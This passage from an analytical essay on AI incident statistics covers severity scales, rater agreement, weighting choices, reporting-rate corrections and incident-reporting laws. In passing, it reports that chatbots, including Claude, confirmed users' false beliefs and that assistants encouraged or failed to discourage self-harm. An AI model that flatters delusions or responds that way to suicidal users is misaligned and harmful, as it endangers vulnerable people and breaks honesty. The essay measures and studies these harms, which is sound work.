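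The same word can also mean different things on different scales. A broken leg is "moderate" on CSET's scale and "minor" on MIT FutureTech's, and a single death is "severe" on CSET's and "substantial" on MIT FutureTech's. If an analyst switched from CSET's scale to MIT FutureTech's halfway through a series and matched the levels by name, harm would appear to become milder even if nothing had changed.

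CSET's annotators graded 46 of the 100 incidents as negligible, 19 as minor, 12 as moderate and 6 as severe, and marked 16 as unclear. That leaves at most one "critical" incident. People died in eight of the 100, so at least one fatal incident must have been graded below "severe" or marked unclear. Uncertainty about whether the AI system had caused the death might explain this, but an analyst who looked for deaths only among the "severe" and "critical" incidents would have missed at least one fatal incident.

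When CSET revised its approach, it left severity for later. Hoffmann and Frase (2023), in *Adding Structure to AI Harm*, concentrate on whether harm occurred at all, which had proved difficult to determine. They separate tangible harm, such as an injury or a financial loss, from intangible harm, such as a violation of rights. Annotators agreed most consistently on deaths and disagreed more often on intangible harm. In one case, a Scottish football club's AI-powered camera kept mistaking a referee's bald head for the ball, so viewers missed much of the match. Some people would call that an inconvenience, while others would say it distressed the fans or the referee.

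Hoffmann and Frase define a near miss as a case in which only luck, randomness or an unusual intervention prevented harm. They distinguish near misses from actual harm only when the harm is tangible. For intangible harm, the reports often lacked the detail needed to tell actual harm from potential harm, and the line between the two was itself less clear.

### The June 2026 pilot

Before 2026, the main evidence about the tracker's accuracy came from informal spot-checks. From these, Mylius estimated that about 20% of incidents might have a severity grade one or two points away from a human's. These gaps were more common in categories that depend on wording than in those with numerical limits, and a few incidents had much larger gaps.

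The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a small pilot study of ten incidents, one from each of seven areas of risk and an extra one from each of the three most common areas. Two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research read the incident reports separately. They followed the same instructions as the model and could not use outside information.

Each reviewer gave every incident a severity grade in each of the ten original categories, which produced 100 pairs of grades to compare. They also classified each incident by its risk level under the EU AI Act, its cause, its area of risk and a more specific subtype. They then discussed their disagreements and reached a consensus, which the researchers used to judge the models.

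Before that discussion, the reviewers' weighted kappa for severity was 0.31, which is "fair" agreement on a widely used set of labels, the second-lowest band above zero. Their kappa for the EU AI Act's risk levels was 0.56, or "moderate", but this comes from only ten pairs of ratings.

The researchers then tested eight models: Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.6; Google's Gemma 3 27B and Gemini 3 Flash Preview; Kimi K2.5; and OpenAI's GPT-5.2. The tracker was using Sonnet 4 at the time. With the original instructions, several models matched or beat the human figure for severity, most clearly Haiku 4.5, Gemma 3 27B and Kimi K2.5. Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2.5 were the strongest across all five classifications.

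The models had the most trouble with the EU AI Act's risk levels, on which four of the eight agreed with the consensus less than chance would predict. The researchers asked Opus 4.6 to read the models' explanations and suggest five clarifications to the instructions. With all five, Opus matched or beat the human figure on every classification. The improvement may not carry over to other incidents, because the researchers developed and tested the clarifications on the same ten. They plan to reserve a set of human-reviewed incidents for later checks.

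They also ran each model three times on every incident to see how often it repeated its answer. Average self-consistency across the five classifications ranged from 94% for Opus 4.6 to 69% for Haiku 4.5. Yet Haiku was among the three models that most clearly beat the human figure for severity. Consistency makes trends less noisy, but it doesn't prove accuracy, since a model that called every harm "negligible" would be perfectly consistent.

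### What "as good as humans" means here

The team says that the model agrees with the expert consensus about as well as two experts agree with each other. How reassuring that is depends on how well the experts agreed. Weighted kappa compares the disagreement between two raters with the disagreement that chance would produce:

$$\kappa_w = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i,j}(i-j)^2\,O_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j}(i-j)^2\,E_{ij}}$$

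Here $O_{ij}$ is the share of cases that the first rater put at level $i$ and the second at level $j$. $E_{ij}$ is the share expected if each rater used each level just as often as they actually did but assigned the levels to cases at random. Squaring the gap makes a difference of three levels count nine times as much as a difference of one. A kappa of 0.31 means the reviewers' squared disagreement was 69% of what random assignment would have produced.

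So a model that matches this figure has met a low standard. The comparison also favors the model, because the researchers compared the reviewers with each other but the model with the consensus. A consensus should contain fewer errors than one person's grades, so it is easier to agree with.

Weighted kappa behaves much like a correlation. If the reviewers made independent errors of similar size, and their discussion always led to the right answer, each reviewer's agreement with the consensus would be about $\sqrt{0.31}$, or 0.56. A model that scored 0.40 against the consensus would then beat the published human figure of 0.31 while grading less accurately than either reviewer. The real consensus is surely imperfect, so 0.56 is only a rough guide. A fairer test would check whether the model agrees with each reviewer's original grades as well as the reviewers agree with each other.

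### A table full of "negligible"

The reviewers may have agreed often despite the low kappa. Both probably graded most of the 100 pairs "negligible", because few incidents involve more than two or three of the ten types of harm. When nearly all grades are the same, two raters would agree most of the time by chance, and kappa measures only agreement beyond that level.

Suppose two reviewers grade 100 harms. They agree on level 1 for 90 of them and level 2 for two. They disagree on the other eight, and each reviewer grades four of these at level 2 and four at level 1. They agree on 92% of the grades, but chance alone would produce 89% agreement, so kappa is only 0.29. The table below makes one change to this example at a time.

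| Grades | Exact agreement | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Original example | 92% | 0.29 |
| One disagreement is 1 against 4 instead of 1 against 2 | 92% | 0.16 |
| One of the two harms they both graded 2 is a 4 for both | 92% | 0.70 |
| They agree on 46 harms at level 1 and 46 at level 2 | 92% | 0.84 |

In the second and third rows, a single harm out of 100 moves kappa from 0.29 to 0.16 or 0.70, so the pilot's 0.31 could have been very different with another ten incidents. The 100 pairs are also less informative than 100 independent pairs would be, because a reviewer who misunderstands one report can get several of its grades wrong.

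The most important figure for a severity-weighted count is how often the reviewers agree when there is some harm to grade, and neither exact agreement nor kappa measures this. In the original example, at least one reviewer saw more than negligible harm in ten cases, and the reviewers agreed on only two of those. The best remedy is to publish the full table of grades, which would take a few lines.

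The pilot also leaves out the three newest categories. Psychological and epistemic harm are intangible, so reviewers may well agree less on them than on physical harm or financial loss. The tracker's overview still says no systematic validation study is complete, and the team plans a larger study.

### How the choice of weights can reverse a trend

Even if every incident were graded perfectly, analysts would still have to choose how much weight to give each grade. Suppose a database records the following incidents in two periods of equal length. The last two rows apply different weights to minor, moderate and severe incidents.

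| | First period | Second period | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | 30 | 60 | |
| Moderate | 12 | 6 | |
| Severe | 2 | 1 | |
| Raw count | 44 | 67 | +52% |
| Weights 1, 2, 3 | 60 | 75 | +25% |
| Weights 1, 10, 100 | 350 | 220 | −37% |

Harm rises with the first set of weights and falls with the second, although the incidents are the same. Suppose each level counts $r$ times as much as the one below it. The second period has 30 more minor incidents, six fewer moderate ones and one fewer severe one, so the total falls whenever

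$$6r + r^2 > 30$$

which happens when $r$ is above about 3.2. A person who thinks that a moderate incident is three times as bad as a minor one would conclude that harm had risen, and a person who thinks it is four times as bad would conclude that it had fallen.

Steep weights also make the total depend on a few grades. If a reviewer regrades one of the second period's moderate incidents as severe, the total with weights of 1, 10 and 100 rises from 220 to 310, and most of the apparent improvement disappears. A second such regrade raises it to 400, above the first period's total. Those two incidents are 3% of the 67, and Mylius's spot-checks suggested that a human might change the grades of about 20% of incidents. With weights of 1, 2 and 3, the same two regrades raise the total only from 75 to 77.

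It is possible to tell in advance when the weights will matter. Let $N_k$ be the number of incidents at level $k$ or worse, and set $w_0 = 0$. The weighted total is then

$$\sum_k w_k n_k = \sum_k (w_k - w_{k-1})\,N_k$$

As long as worse incidents never get a smaller weight, every difference in brackets is zero or more. If every $N_k$ rises or stays level, no such choice of weights can make the total fall. In the example, the number of incidents of any severity rises from 44 to 67, but the number that are moderate or worse falls from 14 to 7, and the number of severe ones falls from 2 to 1. Because these counts move in different directions, whether the total rises or falls depends on the weights. Readers can run this check themselves, since the tracker's filters let them select incidents above a chosen level.

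In *AI Harmonics*, Vei, Giudici and colleagues (2025) argue that precise severity scores are often arbitrary. They try to avoid numerical weights by ranking types of harm using only the order of the severity levels. In their data, political and physical harms were the most concentrated across severity levels, which they take as a sign that these harms need attention first. They say that, on ordered data, a linear formula can convert between their measure and the Criticality Index, an average of ranks from research on cyber risk.

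Averaging severity ranks works better for comparing types of harm than for following a trend, since the average does not grow with the number of incidents. If the levels are ranked 1, 2 and 3, the average in the example falls from 1.36 to 1.12, even though the total using those numbers as weights rises. Such an average also treats the step from minor to moderate as equal to the step from moderate to severe, which is itself a judgement about weights.

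### Weights from prison sentences and crash costs

Criminologists faced the same problem with crime figures, where a rise in shoplifting can hide a fall in murders. Statistics Canada's Crime Severity Index weights each type of offence by multiplying the share of convicted offenders who go to prison by their average sentence. If half of those convicted of an offence go to prison, for an average of 200 days, its weight is 100. If 5% go to prison, for an average of 40 days, the weight is 2. The Cambridge Crime Harm Index, developed in England, instead uses the starting points in official sentencing guidelines. Both indexes base their weights on the decisions of institutions that have compared many offences, rather than on the analyst's own judgement.

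Road-safety engineers often weight crashes by cost. They estimate the average cost of a fatal crash, an injury crash and a crash that only damages vehicles, then divide each by the cost of the damage-only crash. If these costs were $10 million, $200,000 and $10,000, the weights would be 1,000, 20 and 1. The cost of a death usually includes an amount based on what people would pay to reduce their risk of dying. If each of 100,000 people would pay $100 to avoid a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death.

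Some road agencies give fatal and serious-injury crashes the same weight, because luck often decides whether a victim dies and a single death could otherwise dominate a junction's ranking. The same approach would help with the incident counts above. If moderate and severe incidents both weigh 20, the total falls from 310 to 200, and moving an incident between those two levels doesn't change it. The drawback is that a severe incident no longer counts for more than a moderate one.

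Analysts can use prison sentences to weight AI incidents only when the harm resembles a crime. Some countries imprison people for making sexual deepfakes without consent, so an analyst could base the weight for those incidents on the sentence. But a company whose hiring model discriminates will often face a civil claim with no prison sentence, so the discrimination would get a weight of zero. The weight would also change if a parliament created a new offence, although the victims would suffer as much as before.

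Prison sentences reflect blame as well as harm. An attempted murderer can get many years even if the victim is unhurt, and an engineer whose honest mistake leads to a death may not be punished. Using sentences to score severity would therefore give too little weight to the many AI incidents that involve unintended faults.

Costs work better as a measure of psychological harm, at least when somebody becomes ill. Health economists can add up the costs of treatment and lost work, and can ask people what they would give up to avoid depression. This method fails when the victim doesn't recognise the harm. Users often gave good ratings to conversations in which Claude confirmed their false beliefs, and such users would pay nothing to avoid another conversation like that.

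An analyst can score discrimination by estimating lost wages, but discrimination against low earners then counts for less because their wages are lower. Road agencies usually avoid this kind of problem by using the same value for every life, and an incident database could likewise set a standard cost for a lost job. That would still leave out the insult of being treated as inferior. Courts in some countries award money for injured feelings, but these awards differ between legal systems and cover only people who sue.

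Harm to dignity is the hardest to weigh. A woman might pay nothing to prevent a degrading image of herself because she has no money, or because she thinks she should not have to pay for basic respect. Neither reason means that the image did little harm. Treatment costs and lost wages can set a minimum weight, but how far to go above it is an ethical judgement. In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that their own severity levels involve such judgements, and that thresholds favour harms that are easy to quantify, such as deaths and property damage, over diffuse harms and those that fall mainly on marginalised groups.

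### Why similar incidents deserve different grades

Gomez and colleagues used ten cases to test a procedure for deciding which AI incidents call for an international response. They found that the severity scale worked badly for psychological harm and sexual deepfakes. Both reached level 3 in several categories, but neither reached level 4 in any category when the researchers used the numerical descriptions, and the scale had no rule for combining categories. The tracker's newer categories for psychological harm and child sexual abuse fill part of this gap, but they don't provide a rule for combining grades.

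The severity of a harm depends partly on who is hurt. The law treats a sexual deepfake of a child differently from one of an adult, and a chatbot that agrees with a delusion is more dangerous to a user with psychosis. Gomez and colleagues propose adjusting severity for vulnerability and note that AI companies already estimate users' ages and look for signs of mental illness. But the effect of raising severity by one level depends heavily on the weights. With weights of 1, 10 and 100, harm to one vulnerable person counts as much as the same harm to ten others. With weights of 1, 2 and 3, the increase doubles the weight of a minor harm but adds only half to that of a moderate one.

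Severity also depends on whether the harm can be reversed, as a mistaken bank charge can be and a child's years in foster care cannot. One incident can cause both kinds of harm. Security researchers found an exposed database at Moltbook, an online platform for AI agents, and obtained about 35,000 email addresses and 1.5 million access tokens. The company can cancel the tokens, but it cannot make the addresses secret again. Gomez and colleagues check separately whether people can contain the harm, regain control, repair the technical system and restore society to its earlier state.

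That last harm occurred in the Netherlands, where the tax authority used a risk-prediction system that wrongly accused thousands of families of childcare benefit fraud. Many fell into debt, and the authorities took many children into care. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) uses the case to show how hard it is to say when an incident starts and ends, or whether each family's experience is a separate incident. None of the tracker's 13 categories is specific to losing a child to foster care, so a grader has to record it under psychological harm, civil rights or both.

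Whether an analyst counts an event as one incident or many can affect the score more than any other choice. At the peak, users of xAI's chatbot Grok generated about 6,700 sexual images an hour without the subjects' consent. Gomez and colleagues suggest that each image might be at level 2 or 3 and that the millions of images together reach level 4 or 5. If the first four levels have weights of 1, 10, 100 and 1,000, a single level 4 incident scores 1,000 points, while counting every image at level 2 gives 67,000 points for one peak hour. The aggregate grade also seems to rest on judgement, because the researchers report elsewhere that the deepfakes did not reach level 4 under the numerical descriptions.

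Graders often don have all the facts. Paeth and colleagues distinguish information that exists but isn't public, such as a company's logs, from information that nobody can obtain, such as what would have happened without the AI system. On the tracker's scale, a category with no reported harm is rated "negligible", whether investigators ruled harm out or a journalist never asked about it. Badly documented incidents will therefore tend to look mild. Coding the worst case when the outcome is unclear, as Li and colleagues did, biases scores toward greater severity.

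### Remedies

Examples of graded incidents can help reviewers apply the levels consistently. For discrimination, a guide might describe one biased hiring tool at level 2 and another at level 3, then explain the difference. Paeth and colleagues report that better definitions, examples and procedures reduced disagreement between annotators at CSET but did not eliminate it, partly because annotators bring different cultural and personal experience. Examples can also lead reviewers to agree on the wrong level. If the guide wrongly grades a degrading deepfake as negligible, everyone who follows it will make the same mistake.

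A database could rely less on a single severity grade by separately recording the worst harm to any one person, the number of people affected, whether they were especially vulnerable, and whether the harm is reversible. Hoffmann and Frase planned to treat severity and spread as separate dimensions for a similar reason. A regulator worried about children and an insurer worried about financial losses could weight the same records differently. This takes reviewers more time, and many fields will be blank because news reports don't cover them.

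Graders should mark blank fields "unknown" instead of giving them a low grade. The AI Incident Database's Goals, Methods and Failures classification already labels each technical finding as known or potential and includes the text that supports it. The same approach would let an analyst compute a severity-weighted total twice, once with the unknown harms at their lowest plausible level and once at their highest. If the two totals are far apart, improving the incident reports matters more than improving the grading.

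More raters would reduce random disagreement. If a single rater's reliability is $\rho$ and errors are independent, the reliability of the average of $n$ raters is

$$\rho_n = \frac{n\rho}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

If $\rho$ is roughly 0.31, as in the pilot, three raters would reach 0.57, five 0.69 and nine 0.80. Nine people can't realistically read reports on all 1,600 incidents. Running one model nine times is cheap but doesn't have the same effect as using nine raters, because a model that misunderstands a report will probably do so every time. Different models may share blind spots too.

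A better use of human time is to check the incidents that affect the total most. With weights of 1, 10 and 100, the seven moderate and severe incidents in the second period account for 160 of the 220 points, so several people should read all seven. They should also read a random sample of the minor ones, because correcting a severe incident that the model graded as minor would add 99 points.

The team plans to regrade all the incidents with a new model and revised instructions, which avoids mixing two graders' scores in one trend. Keeping the old grades available for comparison would help.

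An analyst can publish totals for a range of weights from existing data with almost no extra work. In the example, the analyst could report the number of incidents at or above each level and state that harm rose if each level counts less than 3.2 times the one below, and fell otherwise. Some readers will find it unsatisfying to have to choose the weight themselves, but an analyst who publishes a single total makes that choice for them without saying so. The range needs defensible limits, because extreme enough weights can make almost any mixed trend go either way. The database's editors could ask people affected by AI incidents how they would compare particular cases, then publish totals for the lowest and highest weights that a reasonable share of them chose.

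## Adjusting incident counts for use and reporting

Even perfect severity grades would cover only the incidents that somebody reported. The number of reports depends on how harmful the systems are, how much people use them, and how likely a harm is to reach the database. If $E$ is the exposure, $h$ the rate of harm per unit of exposure and $r$ the probability that a harm gets recorded, the expected count is

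$$C = E \times h \times r$$

In the clinics example, the number of messages rose by 25% between January and June, and the rate of harm per message rose by 73%. If the staff also went from logging half of the harmful cases to three-quarters, their log would grow from 6 cases to about 20. Nobody could tell from the log alone how much of that increase the model caused.

### Why the chance of being reported varies

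*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes a funnel with six stages between a harm and a public database. Somebody has to detect the harm, recognise that an AI system was involved, and make a record that survives. The record has to reach someone who will report it, the database has to pick up the report, and the report has to fit the database's definition of an incident. If half the cases that reach each stage get through it, the database will contain 1 in 64 of all cases. If the share getting through one stage then rises to three-quarters, the count rises by half with no change in harm.

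Gradual harms are often missed at the first stages of reporting. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, notes that growing dependence or subtle persuasion rarely produces a single event to report. Media coverage also changes over time because public attention to AI brings in more reports, while incidents that have become routine attract less coverage, according to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026). The researchers suspect the second effect is by far the larger.

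Counts also depend on who publishes incidents. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) points out that databases built from news stories over-represent large, English-speaking AI companies. In *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a catalogue of failures by AI agents, one independent research site supplies more records than any other source. If that site closed, the count would fall even if agents failed just as often.

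AI incident databases can have very different totals. When Mengesha and colleagues compared two of them, the AI Incident Database had 1,460 incidents and the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor had 9,218, plus 5,312 hazards. The OECD's monitor collects news automatically and groups articles that appear within four days of each other, so a follow-up story months later can be counted as a new incident.

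*Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) describes how an analyst who doesn't know the reporting rate can still work out which changes in harm the count rules out. If a count doubles, and anywhere between 50% and 90% of incidents go unreported in each period, the true number could have fallen by as much as 60% or risen as much as tenfold.

Mengesha and colleagues get narrower answers by assuming that biases are stable. If the reporting rate is the same in both years, it cancels out when the analyst divides one year's figure by the other's. The assumption is reasonable for mandatory crash reports, but much less so for a subject like chatbots and suicide, where lawsuits and news stories multiplied within two years.

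### One question, two estimates and four trajectories

The framework first requires the analyst to write down exactly what to count, as a question with four parts (SORT): the subject at risk, the opportunity for harm, the risk event and the timeframe. In the paper's main example, the subject is conversations between US users and chat assistants. The opportunity arises when the user seeks support for suicidal thoughts or self-harm. The risk event is the assistant encouraging or failing to discourage them, and the timeframe is a calendar year.

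The analyst then estimates the total harm and the exposure in two periods, using the best available tier of evidence:

1. An authoritative source, such as a crash registry, gives the figure directly.
2. The analyst combines several partial sources.
3. Experts suggest a plausible range.
4. The analyst abstains, because the experts can't agree or their range spans more than a factor of 100.

Dividing harm by exposure gives the harm per use, and the trends in harm and exposure together determine how it changes over time. The harm per use gets the confidence level of the weaker of the two estimates.

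| | Harm per use rises | Harm per use falls |
|---|---|---|
| **Exposure rises** | Escalating | Mitigating |
| **Exposure falls** | Concentrating | Receding |

The label "mitigating" can mislead, because total harm still grows if exposure rises faster than harm per use falls. The researchers therefore advise reading the label alongside the estimates.

To allow for error, the analyst gives each estimate an uncertainty factor. A factor of 2 on an estimate of 4 million means a 95% range of 2 to 8 million. A program draws thousands of sets of values from these ranges and tries to classify each set. It marks a set as unclassifiable if either trend is within about 5% of flat.

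### The estimate for chatbots and self-harm

No source counts the conversations in the SORT question, so the researchers combined partial sources (tier 2):

1. They estimated how many people in the US used any chat assistant each week, from ChatGPT's user numbers, its share of web traffic and the share of its users in the US. The result rose from 34 million in January 2024 to 243 million in December 2025.
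2. They assumed that 0.15% of these users had a relevant conversation each week, which is OpenAI's figure for explicit signs of suicidal planning.
3. They multiplied by the share of undesired answers, which they took as 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October.

| | 2024 | 2025 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant conversations (exposure) | 4 million | 12 million | 3 |
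| Harmful conversations | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7 |
| Harmful share | 60% | 33% | 0.55 |

The paper prints the last ratio as 3/1.7, but the 0.55 it reports comes from 1.7/3, using the unrounded values. Exposure rose and harm per use fell, so the trajectory is "mitigating".

Harm in this model climbed until July 2025 and then dropped sharply, but the yearly totals don't show this reversal. The inputs imply about 133,000 harmful conversations in January 2024 and 126,000 in December 2025, although the number of users had grown sevenfold. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that their classifier can't detect changes within a period.

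The program gave a weight of 58.6% to "mitigating", 31.6% to "unclassifiable" and 9.8% to "escalating". With the published inputs, harm per use falls in about 82% of draws and rises in about 14%, so the 58.6% is not the probability that it fell. The framework treats such a split as doubt about the direction. It subtracts the smaller figure from the larger, divides the difference of just under 70% between "mitigating" and "escalating", and assigns the rest to "unclassifiable".

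The draws also treat errors in harm and exposure as independent, but the two are closely linked in this estimate because the researchers calculated harm by multiplying exposure by the share of bad answers. If they overestimated the number of users, both figures are too high by the same proportion and the harmful share doesn't change. The uncertainty in that share comes mainly from uncertainty about the quality of the answers.

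Incident databases added little. In the AI Incident Database, a language model found two matching incidents in 2024 and 12 in 2025, and estimated 10,014 to 110,025 cases of harm in 2025. Nearly all of those cases came from two entries about general patterns, one of which reported OpenAI's own figures on suicidal users. In the OECD's monitor, matches rose from 8 in 2024 to 77 in 2025, but after the researchers removed duplicates and general articles, one incident remained in 2024 and three in 2025.

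### What the estimate can't detect

The harmful share of 60% in 2024 is an input the researchers chose, not a finding, so dividing 2.4 million by 4 million only recovers it. The 33% for 2025 is likewise an average of their three assumed shares, weighted by the number of users in each month.

The estimate therefore can't show a change in the users. OpenAI measured the 0.15% once, in October 2025, and warned that such figures may change as its users' behaviour changes. If the true share was 0.10% in 2024, there were only 1.6 million harmful conversations that year, and harm grew 2.5-fold instead of 1.7-fold. The harmful share would still be 60%, because the error affects harm and exposure equally. The users in crisis might also have become younger, or begun to hold much longer conversations, in which assistants fail more often. The estimated fall in harm per use would be the same, because it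 comes entirely from test scores.

Those scores come from test conversations that OpenAI made deliberately difficult, and the company says its error rates on them do not represent normal traffic, so the totals of 2.4 and 4 million are probably too high. The trend could still be right if answers improved as much in ordinary conversations as in difficult ones.

The estimate's inputs imply that undesired answers fell by 87%, from 60% to 8%, but other evidence suggests a smaller improvement. On suicide and self-harm, OpenAI's clinicians found only 52% fewer undesired answers from the October version of GPT-5 than from GPT-4o. A reduction of that size would lower the share from 60% to 29%. Even if the whole improvement had arrived in August, the harmful share for 2025 would be about 42%, assuming that the number of users grew steadily through the year. With the same uncertainty factors, the weight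 on "mitigating" would drop to about a third, and the weight on "unclassifiable" would be more than half.

The estimate's last step, from 20% to 8%, has better support than the one before it. It is a 60% fall, close to the 65% fall that OpenAI estimated for real traffic after the October update. OpenAI's two other published sets of self-harm tests showed falls of 47% and 44%. The larger step, from 60% to 20%, has no similar check against real traffic. The researchers also applied GPT-4o's score to months before that model existed, and ChatGPT's scores to every other assistant, while ChatGPT's share of users fell from about 80% to about 60%.

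Harm per use probably fell, since all of OpenAI's measurements point the same way. But the paper's rating of "medium" confidence seems too high for a trend that depends on one company's test scores. OpenAI could provide much better evidence by using the same instructions to grade a random sample of real conversations every month.

### Robotaxi crashes and cases without an answer

The framework works better where companies have to report harm. US rules require operators to report self-driving vehicle crashes to NHTSA, and Mengesha and colleagues counted 537 crashes with injury or property damage in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025. They estimated that the vehicles drove 57 million miles in 2024 and 187 million in 2025. The crash rate therefore fell from 9.4 to about 5.4 per million miles, and "mitigating" got a weight of 91%.

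The 2025 mileage is the weakest part of the analysis. The researchers estimated it by scaling up Waymo's own figures, assuming that Waymo drove about 58% of all self-driving miles. That share is the average of 49% (Waymo's share of miles up to May 2025) and 68% (its share of crash reports). Using 49% gives a 2025 rate of about 4.4 crashes per million miles, and using 68% gives about 7.5. Both are below the 2024 rate, so the conclusion doesn't depend on which share is used.

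The researchers declined to answer three other questions. One was how often AI-enabled cyberattacks cause data breaches at large financial firms. Recorded breaches at large firms fell from 117 to 50, while breaches across the whole sector rose from 927 to 1,300, and nobody knows how many attacks failed. Another was about wrongful arrests after facial recognition errors. No national record shows how often state and local police run facial recognition searches.

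The third case was about investment scams that use deepfakes. Investment fraud complaints to the FBI rose from about 48,000 to 73,000, but only about 5% of mass-market fraud victims complain to an authority or consumer body. The number of people scammers tried and failed to deceive is unknown because attackers don't report their failures, which makes exposure to deliberate harm especially hard to estimate. Abstaining is the right result in all three cases, and it also shows which missing data a regulator could ask for.

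### Six phases and three corrections

*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) follows a type of incident over many years and assigns each month to a phase. The idea comes from epidemic surveillance, where officials must act on incomplete case counts. The two papers share three authors, so they aren't independent proposals.

The six phases are:

- no evidenced occurrence
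- rare occurrence
- rapid expansion, when incidents grow faster than use
- endemic and unmitigated, when the rate stays high
- endemic and mitigated, when incidents continue at a lower rate
- rare and mitigated

A set of rules assigns the phase based on the current level of risk and its trend over three months. The researchers propose making three corrections to the count before applying these rules.

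Reporting delays make recent months look safer than they were. If 40% of incidents normally reach the database within a month, and last month has four so far, the corrected count is ten. For self-driving vehicles, the mean delay between an incident and its report was 170 days. A curve fitted to these delays has a median of about 17 days, so a few very late reports account for most of the mean.

**Exposure.** They divide the count by a measure of use. For vehicles, this was the autonomous miles that companies report to the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV). Those figures were available only from December 2020 to November 2024, so the phases for earlier years use raw counts.

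**Media attention.** They applied this correction only to deepfakes, because they judged that media spikes about vehicles were too brief to matter. The expected number of incidents $\mu_t$ in month $t$ is

$$\log \mu_t = a + b_1 t + b_2 t^2 + b_3 M_t + \log E_t$$

where $M_t$ measures Google searches for "deepfake" and $E_t$ is the exposure. A rise of one standard deviation in searches went with 1.88 times as many incidents, but the result was not statistically significant ($p = 0.121$). Searches may also rise because deepfakes are doing more harm, in which case the correction removes part of the trend it is supposed to uncover.

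### Comparison with California's collision reports

Companies that test self-driving vehicles in California must report every collision to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) within ten days. These reports offer a rare chance to check the AI Incident Database, which is based on news coverage. One study took 75 incidents from the database, dated between July 2014 and February 2025, and compared those from 2019 onwards with the DMV reports. The database had at most four incidents a month, while the DMV had up to 22 collisions a month.

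The monthly counts in the two records had a correlation of 0.12. Allowing for a two-month delay raised it only to 0.20, so late reporting can't explain the mismatch. A month was in the same phase in both records 15.3% of the time, compared with 9.7% expected by chance, which gives a kappa of only 0.062.

The records diverged after October 2023, when a car operated by Cruise, then Waymo's main rival in California, struck a pedestrian and dragged her. Cruise suspended operations, and its collisions in the DMV's record dropped from between six and eight a month to near zero. In the AI Incident Database, however, the average level of risk over the next six months was slightly higher than before, which the researchers attribute to media coverage.

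Part of the disagreement comes from the design of the comparison. The database had no incidents in 54% of the months, which put those months in the "no evidenced occurrence" phase. The DMV's record never fell into that phase, so the two could not have matched in those months. In the remaining months they matched about a third of the time, which is still poor. The paper also gives the overlap as 85 months, though January 2019 to February 2025 is 74.

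The records don't cover the same events either. The 75 incidents include some outside California and some that were not collisions, such as a navigation app directing drivers towards a wildfire. The low kappa is good evidence that the database can't replace California's collision record, but weaker evidence about media bias, because two accurate records of different events would also disagree.

The number of incidents stayed roughly flat while the rate per million miles fell, but the decline could easily be chance ($p = 0.274$). The researchers attribute the number of incidents to growth in driving rather than rising danger, which is plausible, but the figures alone don't establish it.

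### What expert reading added

The researchers then read the incident reports as experts on self-driving cars might. They set aside Tesla's cars, which had human supervisors, and concentrated on California. They assumed that companies rarely make their cars more dangerous, so risk depends mainly on miles driven, and looked for reports that indicated a change in deployment. They found three: Waymo's first incident in February 2016, Cruise's arrival by June 2022 and its exit in October 2023.

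Abraham and colleagues say that this reading recovered boundaries that the statistics had missed. The match is approximate, since an algorithm applied to the DMV's collisions placed the nearest changes in December 2021 and August 2023, six and two months earlier than the boundaries from the reading. The researchers did the reading themselves and had the collision data for comparison, so the exercise doesn't show how well an independent panel would do.

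For gradual harm, the main problem is the assumption that cars don't become more dangerous. Waymo's August 2025 update made its cars more likely to pass stopped school buses, and an expert who assumed that safety never declines would have attributed the extra violations to more driving. The researchers concede that their interpretation identifies changes in deployment, not underlying risk, but it still used information that the count lacks, such as which company was involved and where it operated.

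### Deepfakes: a clear shift with an uncertain label

No authority counts deepfakes, so the researchers had no benchmark for their 296 incidents from March 2017 to September 2025. They estimated exposure from the popularity of eight deepfake programs on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. They counted the "stars" that users gave each program and halved the value of a star every 24 months. Stars measure interest among programmers, so the proxy misses people who make deepfakes with a commercial app.

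With the corrections applied, the level of risk rose in March 2022 and stayed higher for the remaining 43 months, at 0.43 standard deviations above the long-run average. The raw count didn't surge until 2023. A shift still appeared under several alternative settings, although its date moved as far back as September 2021.

The phase label was less stable. The six-phase rules classify the 43 months as "endemic and mitigated". The researchers preferred a simpler scheme that classifies them as "endemic unmitigated", because they knew of no measure that had lastingly reduced the risk. When they divided the series more finely, February to September 2025 became "rare and mitigated", because the programs had gained so many stars that the rate per unit of exposure had fallen back to average. Yet that period had 13.2 incidents a month, the most of any period. A government that relied on the label could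 conclude either that it needed to act urgently or that the problem was under control, depending on settings that few officials would see.

Abraham and colleagues also argue that a reliable phase is of little use if nobody can respond to it. Cruise could take its cars off the road, but no company or regulator can recall software that anonymous users have already copied. They suggest acting through platforms instead, and cite a sharp fall in the adjusted risk after TikTok changed its deepfake policy in August 2020. The evidence for that effect is thin, because the database was gaining only about one deepfake incident every three to five months at the time, and the researchers compared three months before the change with three months after it.

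## Incident-reporting laws and gradual harm

California's collision reports are more complete than a news-based database because the law requires them. The EU, California and New York have passed laws that require companies to report AI incidents, but only those that meet a threshold of harm or danger. Many smaller harms can accumulate without any one of them meeting that threshold.

| Law | Who must report | What triggers a report | Deadline | Start |
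|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Death, serious harm or a breach of fundamental-rights law | 2, 10 or 15 days | In practice, December 2027 or August 2028 |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | Death, bodily injury, catastrophe or certain kinds of deception by a model | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk to life | January 2026 |
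| New York's RAISE Act | Developers of frontier models | The same as in California | 72 hours | January 2027 |

### What triggers a report

The EU's AI Act dates from 2024. Its high-risk category includes systems for hiring, education, law enforcement and access to essential services. Article 3(49) defines a "serious incident" as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of these results:

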